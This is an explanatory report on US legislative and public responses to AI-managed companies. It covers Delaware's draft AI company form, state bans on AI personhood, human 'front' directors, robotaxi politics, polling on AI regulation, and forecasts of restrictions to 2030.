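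The AIC would still have exactly one member, who would have to keep enough money in it to meet a minimum set by the Secretary of State. If the company lost its AI manager, the member would have to run it and appoint another AI within 30 days. The member would also name a living person as its representative. Because many legal wrongs depend on what somebody knew or intended, the draft presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its actions.

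The member would not owe the company's debts unless they failed to fund it properly, used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, finds this protection too generous and poorly justified. Owners of an ordinary LLC have similar protection, but somebody harmed by a careless human manager can often sue the manager as well as the company. An AIC would have no human manager to sue, so the victim might recover only what the company had in the bank.

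The trial might reveal little about public tolerance because the draft, read literally, lets an AIC sell to other companies but not to ordinary shoppers. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. This exclusion may be unintended, since the draft also requires the AIC to tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints.

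According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of 19 November 2026. TechSpot expects it to be introduced next year. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan in October and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting such state initiatives.

### State laws against AI personhood

Other states, including Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have moved in the opposite direction by passing laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Tennessee's bill passed by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in June, but AI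 Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had signed it.

These four laws barely affect a business like Andon Market, whose AI doesn't claim to be a legal person and acts for a company that already is one. They might not stop Bayern's method either, because it gives software control of a company without making the software a legal person.

Newer bills go further. Ohio's House Bill 469 would forbid an AI to serve as an officer or director. A similar Missouri bill, SB 859, would also declare AI incapable of bearing fault or liability (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). Another Missouri Senate bill, *SB 1474*, would void any attempt to appoint an AI as a manager and bar AI from owning property.

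| State | What the measure does | Latest reported status | Formal bar on AI managers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 | No |
| Tennessee | Denies AI personhood | Signed in 2026 | No |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 | Not reported |
| Ohio | Denies personhood and company office | Pending in June 2026 | Yes |
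| Missouri | Denies personhood, company office and property | Pending in June 2026 | Yes |
| Wisconsin | Denies personhood, company office and property | Introduced | Yes |
| Kentucky | Denies personhood and use of AI as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 | Not reported |
| Delaware | Lets an AI manage a new type of company | Draft, not yet introduced in November 2026 | No, it would allow them |

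The Regulatory Review also listed bills in South Carolina and Washington. Most of these legislatures have finished their 2026 sessions, and sponsors usually have to reintroduce a bill that didn't pass. Ohio's session runs until the end of December. Support for such bills isn't confined to Republicans. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) attributes the Kentucky proposal to Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator.

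If they passed, the Ohio and Missouri bills would prevent a company from listing Luna as its manager, but they would not clearly stop a human manager from approving everything Luna proposed.

### Could a human front defeat these laws?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run* (2026) that laws against AI founders and managers would be trivial to work around, even if every country had them. Governments might enforce the letter of the law, but an AI could make all the decisions while a human frontman signed the paperwork. His argument is about future AI much more capable than today's language models.

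Several facts support this view. Company law mostly concerns who holds an office, not who thought of a decision. Directors have always taken advice, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a director considered an AI's proposal or approved it without reading it. Professional nominee directors already lend their names to companies for a fee. US authorities are also badly placed to find out who controls a company, and since March 2025 American companies have not had to report their owners to the federal government.

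A front would also be cheap for many businesses. In the earlier break-even example, a firm with revenue of 100 raised its profit from 10 to 35 by replacing its managers with an AI. Paying a front 2 would leave it with 33. But a rival that kept its managers and gave them AI tools earned 25, so if a front cost more than 10, AI management would be less profitable than keeping the managers, even if no customers left.

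Personal liability alone is unlikely to raise the price that far. Suppose the firm's revenue is $1 million, and the front faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $500,000 in damages. The expected cost is $5,000 a year, or 0.5% of revenue. To reach 10%, the chance would have to be 20% a year, which is implausible for a firm that obeys the law. A person with no savings might charge very little, because a court can't collect money they don't have.

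Other penalties are harder to ignore. Anyone responsible for a US company's payroll taxes who wilfully fails to pass them on to the government becomes personally liable for them. A German managing director who misses the deadline for filing for insolvency can go to prison, so taking that job without watching the accounts would be reckless. Swedish company law targets fronts more directly by forbidding the appointment of a board member who doesn't intend to take part in the board's work, unless there are special reasons.

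A front can create risks for the owner too. An interviewee in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* explains that liability can pass from a legal person to its parent company, depending partly on whether the business kept up its corporate formalities. Owners who want to protect their own money therefore have a reason to hire someone who keeps proper records.

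Professional licences can force real supervision. American engineers may not put their seal on plans unless they prepared them or supervised the work, and an engineer who breaks this rule by stamping plans for a fee can lose the licence. An AI-run engineering firm would therefore need human engineers to check its designs, and more of them as it grew. But those engineers could still have no say in the firm's prices, hiring or choice of clients.

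Audits are a weaker safeguard. Medium-sized and large GmbHs must have their accounts audited, and an auditor may ask who authorised a payment and what they checked. But the purpose of an audit is to check whether the accounts are right, and an AI could keep accurate accounts. Most private American companies have no general legal duty to hire an auditor.

Using one front for many firms creates a different problem. Byrnes points out that a person might ask why they should create one great business when AI could create 100,000. If that person also signed for all of them and worked 2,000 hours a year, each company would get 72 seconds of their attention a year, which no court would consider supervision. Regulators might also notice the same name on thousands of filings, though the owner could hire more fronts.

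Byrnes is therefore probably right about small American companies in unlicensed trades, where one signature is easy to get and nobody inspects how the owner makes decisions. The claim is weaker for German companies and licensed professions, where a person acting as a front can lose money, a career or even their freedom. A law requiring human judgement on specific decisions, as European data protection law does for some hiring, would also be harder to evade than one requiring only a human manager, because a rejected applicant could challenge the decision.

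Some opponents of companies without people think governments can do more. Jerry Davis, in *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, says governments already have the tools to prevent such companies, if they choose to use them. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that AI personhood would be disastrous and recommend, among other things, control by human beings. That would rule out Bayern's company without members. To rule out a person serving as a front as well, the law would have to define control by what the person does and require some proof of it.

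### How a human role can become nominal

Human managers could also become fronts without anybody planning it. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a speculative fiction piece in the newsletter Strange Cities, looks back from 2041. In the story, companies first automate separate tasks while managers watch for errors. Then they find that management can be automated too, and firms slow to change go out of business because they can't compete on price.

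In this story, nearly every country still requires human directors in 2041, and several require human officers. Each year, the people in those jobs delegate a little more to AI because it does the work well and their competitors are delegating too. They gradually become figureheads without breaking any rule, as AI comes to do much or all of their work.

This drift is harder to legislate against than a deliberate front, because a director who relies on an AI for 60% of the work this year and 70% next year never decides to stop managing. The story is explicitly not a prediction, and its order of events may be wrong. Its companies give up human management gradually, whereas Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop from the start. Delaware's draft would also recognise AI managers long before most of the story's governments stop requiring human directors.

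In the story, the legal response goes beyond human signatures. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the EU make companies that supply AI services liable if those services help a business break the law. The main suppliers then refuse such work. Small suppliers in a grey market take it on and go bankrupt when their clients get caught. Real human fronts could fail as a safeguard in the same way, because owners could choose people with little to lose.

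### Would the public accept a signature?

People who object to AI-run businesses may want a human in charge for different reasons. A customer with a broken mug may be satisfied with a human front who has money and a working telephone number. But a job applicant who wants a person to judge their application gets nothing from a front who signs the rejection without reading it. In the Rutgers survey, a third of Americans would let AI only assist with hiring. They would have good reason to feel cheated if the human's final decision were a formality.

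People already accept that the person who signs is not always the person who decides. Chief executives sign accounts that other people prepared, and few customers think this dishonest. But the executive can question those people and is supposed to know enough to spot something wrong. The public might extend the same tolerance to a shop owner who reads the AI's reports every week and sometimes overrules it. They would find it harder to accept a stranger hired to sign for 500 companies.

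Openness probably matters as well. Under the Delaware draft, a company managed by AI would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or "AIC" in its name. An ordinary LLC with a human front could use any name and might never mention the AI. It would also avoid the AIC's capital requirements and activity logs. The owners with the most to fear from customers' disapproval would therefore have the strongest reason to choose the front. If a journalist exposed it, they would have to explain why they hadn't used the legal form that required them to disclose the AI.

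## How public opposition becomes new law

A scandal about a human front could also lead legislators to change the law. A business that is legal this year may be illegal next year, even if its customers are content. Public dislike alone seldom changes the law. Eriksson's respondents rated an AI matchmaker lower than a driverless car or an AI psychologist, yet US legislators have restricted driverless cars and AI therapy but apparently not AI matchmakers. Unions and professional associations represent drivers and therapists but barely represent matchmakers.

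Legislators are also more likely to act after an incident makes the news, and when voters in both parties want them to. If a regulator can already suspend a business, legislators may not have to act.

### What voters ask for

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. In March 2026, 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government was doing too little to regulate it, up from 69% a year earlier. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes a survey with a wider gap between the parties, in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

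Politicians risk little by criticising AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one (Angelo, 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*). Neither party has a clear lead on the issue yet. Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center suggests that whichever party convinces the public it has the right approach could benefit.

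People can want regulation without wanting a ban. When Quinnipiac asked about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 45% wanted compulsory disclosure, 38% wanted a ban and 11% wanted no federal rule. A fake recording of a candidate is more alarming than an AI that orders stock for a shop, so support for banning AI-run shops might well be lower than 38%, but none of these polls asked about them.

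Most US adults think they should have a legal right to deal with a human instead of an algorithm, according to a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 people. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) puts the share at 70% in its headline but reports a higher figure for each setting.

| Setting | Want a legal right to a human |
|---|---|
| Government | 73% |
| Education and essential services | 74% |
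| Legal proceedings | 76% |
| Medical and mental health care | 79% |
| When an AI "decides against you" | 79% |

Even people who used AI every day or viewed it positively wanted the right to reach a human. But most of these settings involve institutions that people can't easily leave. A patient or a defendant may have no alternative, while a customer who can't get an answer from an AI-run gift shop can buy the gift elsewhere. The last row is the most relevant to business, because it could cover a refused refund or a rejected job application. The AI could still run the business when no one was asking for a human.

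Many people who support regulation may not care enough to campaign for it. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that it would make their own jobs obsolete. Taxi and rideshare drivers are an exception because they can see the cars that might replace them.

### What robotaxi passengers did

Robotaxis are the best available test of what happens when an AI openly takes over a job and customers like the result but organised workers don't. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is the largest American operator. It isn't an AI-run business, because people manage it, so the evidence is more relevant to the politics of lost jobs than to how the public feels about AI managers.

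Passengers have adopted Waymo's robotaxis quickly. The company provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Waymo (2026) counted 15 million rides in 2025. Growth may have slowed since March. Sacra, an investor-research site, still put weekly rides at "more than 500,000" in early November, although Waymo had expanded from about 10 cities to 14. The company had been aiming for a million weekly trips in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

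Driverless cars scored below neutral in Eriksson's survey but, like some AI music, still have many customers. A small minority of the people in 14 large cities could account for the half a million trips taken each week.

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury over 56.7 million miles without a human driver than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the difference is large.

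The incidents that attracted attention mostly involved disruption. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) traces public scrutiny in the city to traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage. A federal lawmaker then proposed federal standards, which *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes as an attempt to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency workers. The proposal would regulate how the cars behave without taking them off the road.

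A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo in February 2024, and protesters against immigration raids burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025. These attacks are weak evidence of broad public opposition to the cars, because a few people can burn a car and the Los Angeles protest was about immigration. Ridership kept growing after both attacks.

### What politicians did

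A regulator with existing powers can act much faster than a legislature. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, without needing a new law, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

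No comparable official can suspend Andon Market for having an AI manager, because the shop has no management licence. An AI-run business in a licensed trade, such as a pharmacy or a childcare centre, would be more vulnerable to suspension after a single bad incident.

In 2026, politicians in several places had to decide whether to let robotaxis in.

| Place | Who needed a new rule | What happened |
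|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | Robotaxi companies | A council committee rejected the bill in November |
| Illinois | Robotaxi companies | A bill for a pilot was stuck in committee in mid-November |
| Massachusetts | Robotaxi companies | The governor dropped a provision that would have legalised them |
| New York | Robotaxi companies | The governor abandoned a plan to admit them |
| Minneapolis | Opponents | The mayor vetoed a rule requiring a human in each car, and the veto stood |

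Drivers' unions were the main opponents. The App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 workers in Massachusetts. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits labour leaders with the provision's removal, based on Boston Globe reporting. The state's economic development secretary confirmed only that officials had listened to labour among others. Petersen (2026), in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, reports that unions also rallied against the company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where several groups told a transportation committee about economic and safety risks.

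The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) estimates that each robotaxi replaces about four human jobs, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026). Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in November, so the union's estimate implies about 16,000 jobs nationwide. That is less than a quarter of the App Drivers Union's membership in Massachusetts. The drivers are mostly opposing job losses they expect, and they have organised before the cars arrive.

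Fear of AI in general is now part of this argument. In an October statement, Janeese Lewis George, then expected to become Washington's next mayor, called it "irresponsible" to rush to legalise driverless cars when AI was about to displace workers (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). A month later the bill failed in committee (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Lewis George's argument doesn't depend on how well the cars drive, and would apply equally to an AI that replaced shop managers.

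Some people who have no stake in driving jobs wanted the service. A Chicago group that campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport told Shepherd that robotaxis could help on the South and West sides, where people live far from trains and buses. The group also worried about traffic and wanted cities to keep some control.

### Why it matters who needs the new law

In the four places where robotaxis stalled, opponents only had to stop a bill, which a committee can do by declining to vote. In Minneapolis, opponents had to pass a rule of their own. They failed because only seven council members voted to override the mayor's veto and nine were needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters of the rule promised to try again.

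An American LLC can already let an AI make its decisions, so AI-run shops, like the robotaxis in Minneapolis, can stay in business if the legislature does nothing. Opponents would therefore find them harder to stop than the defeats in Massachusetts and New York suggest. But a lack of rules can also hold a business back. Claims Journal reports that Waymo launches much more slowly where a city or state has no rules on robotaxis. A bank or landlord might be similarly cautious about an AI-run company whose legal position was unclear.

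A company also benefits when the decision belongs to a government far from the dispute. In August 2023, California's state regulator allowed paid robotaxi rides around the clock in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. Texas, Florida and Tennessee have state laws that stop cities from banning self-driving cars, and Waymo has moved into Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Nashville. Those states also have weaker unions, so their laws may not be the only reason Waymo expanded there.

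Passengers had little influence in the places that refused, partly because few people there had ever taken a driverless ride. Once a service has regular customers, a ban takes something away from them. The order of events could matter as much for AI-run businesses. If thousands of small ones open before anybody organises against them, legislators will hear from people who depend on them. But if the first is a national chain that announces its plans a year ahead, opponents will have that year to organise before it has any customers.

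### Managers are badly organised

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger group with a little at stake. Suppose robotaxis cost 2,000 drivers $20,000 a year each and save a million passengers $50 a year each. The passengers gain $50 million in total and the drivers lose $40 million. But a driver will spend an evening at a council meeting to avoid losing $20,000, and hardly any passenger will do so to save $50.

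The biggest political advantage for owners of AI-run businesses is probably that the managers AI replaces are much harder to organise than drivers. US labour law has excluded supervisors from its union protections since 1947. Managers also work in different trades, often compete with one another for promotion, and may not want to admit that software could do their job.

Other groups could take the managers' place. Shopkeepers have trade associations and would have good reason to complain if an AI-run competitor undercut them. Shop workers' unions might object to an AI boss even if it kept all the staff, since few Americans are willing to work for one. Licensed professionals are in the best position because they have associations, a reputation for protecting the public and a regulator that knows them.

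Incumbent companies don't always resist. Waymo planned its Nashville service with Lyft, whose drivers it would replace. A large retailer might likewise buy AI managers rather than campaign against them, leaving its small competitors to oppose them alone.

### Four kinds of restriction

A law can restrict AI without closing a business. Such a law affects an owner who wants to replace people with AI differently than a law that closes the business.

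| Restriction | Example | What people must still do | Human work as the business grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Illinois, AI therapy, 2025 | Provide all the therapy | Rises with every client |
| Human decision | California, health insurance, 2025 | Decide whether treatment is medically necessary | Rises with every contested claim |
| Right to reach a human | EU, online financial services, 2026 | Answer customers who ask for a person | Rises with requests |
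| Staged permission | Utah, acne prescriptions, 2026 | Check fewer cases as the AI gains experience | Falls per patient |

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy there, and the professional may not let an AI make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may still schedule appointments and do similar office work. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law had the support of an organised profession, through the Illinois branch of the social workers' association, and was in line with the public's unease about AI therapy.

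California's health insurance law, which took effect in January 2025, lets insurers use AI in handling claims, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The public would probably want such a rule even if AI were better at the job. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both to read them, and only 3% wanted the AI alone. A review of studies by Biały and colleagues similarly found more support for AI that adds to human ability than for AI that replaces human judgement.

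The value of requiring a human decision depends on how carefully the person considers each case. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor who signs that quickly is much like a human front who approves whatever an AI manager proposes. Legislators could require reviewers to record their reasons, or could limit how many cases one person may handle, but either measure would make the rule more expensive.

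The right to reach a human is the mildest of the four. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask for a person when a company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice. The right applies before the customer signs a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. An AI-run investment firm could comply by employing a few trained people, and most of its customers might never ask to speak to them. The right would satisfy a customer who wants a question answered, but it would do nothing for workers who have lost their jobs.

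Utah lets AI work more independently after it has performed well under supervision. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

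The share of patients whom physicians check falls quickly under such a scheme. If we assume, for illustration, that the weekly sample covered 10% of patients, physicians would check 550 of the first 1,000 patients but only 1,450 of the first 10,000. The scheme suits objections about performance well, because each stage produces evidence about whether the AI can do the job, but it doesn't address the objection that only a doctor should ever prescribe.

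Minneapolis considered requiring human monitors in autonomous vehicles, a rule that Mayor Jacob Frey called a back-door ban. Its sponsors cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). The monitors would have earned at least the minimum wage, according to Rogelberg's *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026).

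The arithmetic supports Frey. By Sacra's figures, each Waymo makes about 125 trips a week. If a car were on the road for 100 hours a week and its monitor earned $16 an hour, wages would add $12.80 to the cost of each trip. That is about three-quarters of the revenue per trip, which was about $17 in February by Sacra's estimate. A human front is far cheaper because one person can sign for a whole company. Legislators who wanted to make AI management unprofitable would therefore have to require a person for each shop or each decision, not just one for each company.

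All four laws in the table restrict a specific task, but not the management of the company. The Illinois law, for example, does not stop an AI from choosing a clinic's premises, setting its fees and advertising its services while licensed therapists see the clients. Bills such as Ohio's do target management, but a company could satisfy them by appointing a human who manages it in name only.

### What holds legislators back

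States compete for companies, and a state that bans AI managers may lose businesses to Delaware or Utah. American courts generally use the law of the state where a company was formed to decide who may direct it, so an Ohio ban on AI directors might not apply to a Delaware company that sells to Ohioans. Ohio could still regulate conduct within its borders, such as how an AI hires staff in Columbus.

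This pressure isn't always enough. The Massachusetts governor dropped the provision even though it was part of a bill to attract investment. In Illinois, Waymo offers hundreds of full-time jobs, but that is unlikely to persuade a union that expects each car to eliminate four jobs. An AI-run company with few employees would have even less to offer a state.

The federal government is a stronger obstacle to strict rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had shown little interest in overriding the states when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. States have also traditionally regulated licensed professions and taxis, so those rules are probably safer from federal challenge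 than rules about how companies develop AI models.

Spending money helps companies get the laws they want, but it did not always work in New York. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying there in the first half of 2026 and still lost the governor's support. Uber and a group it backed spent $13.8 million and got two of the three changes to insurance law that they wanted. The group's political committee spent almost $12 million on top of that to support the governor's re-election. The comparison suggests that Waymo spent too little, but it involves only two companies, and they had different opponents. Uber faced trial lawyers, who spent $715,000, while Waymo faced drivers, who are a source of votes.

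Small AI-run shops couldn't afford any of this. The companies that supply their AI could, and they would have a reason to spend the money, since they would lose customers with every ban. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light regulation of AI, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Satisfied customers can protect a business too, at least for a while. In 2015 New York City's mayor proposed a limit on new Uber cars, but backed down after the company rallied its passengers. The city imposed a limit in 2018, after several drivers had killed themselves and public sympathy had shifted towards drivers. In California, Uber and similar companies spent about $200 million on a 2020 ballot measure that exempted them from treating drivers as employees, which passed with 59% of the vote. In both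 cases, passengers clearly stood to gain from cheap rides. Customers of an AI-run shop would feel less attached to its AI manager, because a human-run rival could sell them the same goods.

### Bans, licences or nothing

These forecasts cover the United States through 2030. They assume that AI keeps improving and that no disaster turns the public against the technology as a whole.

| Activity | Likeliest legal response | How firm |
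|---|---|---|
| AI therapy | Bans in more states | Firm |
| Refusing medical claims | A required human decision | Firm |
| Prescribing medicines | Staged licences for short lists of drugs | Fairly firm |
| Robotaxis | Permits in some places, refusal in others | Firm overall, weak for any one city |
| Hiring and dismissal | Notice and human review in some states | Fairly firm |
| Investment advice | Existing registration, few new rules | Fairly firm |
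| Childcare | Existing rules that require human carers | Firm for carers, weak for managers |
| Dating | Nothing beyond disclosure | Moderate |
| Shops | Nothing aimed at AI managers | Moderate |
| Services to other businesses | Nothing | Fairly firm |

Forecasts are firmest for health care, where laws already exist, patients can suffer serious harm and the professions are well organised. An AI would face more legal obstacles managing a clinic than a shop, since many states also limit how much control people without a medical licence can have over a medical practice. In childcare, states set minimum numbers of carers for each group of children, so a nursery staffed by robots would already be illegal in practice. Those minimums would not stop an AI from setting the fees, but one frightened parent on television could decide how legislators saw it.

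People dislike unsupervised AI hiring, European law already restricts it, and rejected applicants can complain to employment regulators. But employers will lobby against strict rules, and as a result many states may only require employers to tell applicants that they use AI.

Business services are at the other extreme. Few voters will ever hear of an AI-run firm that processes invoices, its clients can look after themselves, and most of the office staff it displaces have no union. AI-run dating services are more visible, their customers are less able to look after themselves, and public dislike of them is strong. But no profession stands to lose from them, and legislators who wanted to ban AI matchmakers would have to explain why the matching algorithms that dating apps already use are acceptable.

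Shops are the hardest to predict. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that by the end of 2030 at least one state will have a law that stops AI from managing ordinary shops, rather than just barring it from holding a company office. The chance would be much higher if a famous chain dismissed its managers during a recession. Rules about the number of human staff are more likely than either kind of ban, because unions already know how to campaign for them. Since 2025, Long Beach, California, has required food shops and pharmacies to have one employee for every three self-checkout machines, a rule that an AI-run shop with human assistants could meet.

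Such rules can long outlast the reasons for them. In 1949, after a discount petrol station drew customers away from its competitors, New Jersey's station owners persuaded the state to ban self-service pumps as a fire hazard. Drivers in most other states have filled their own tanks for decades, and Oregon dropped most of its similar ban in 2023, but New Jersey has kept its ban for 77 years. A staffing rule for AI-run shops, adopted because the AI made mistakes, could likewise survive after the mistakes stopped.
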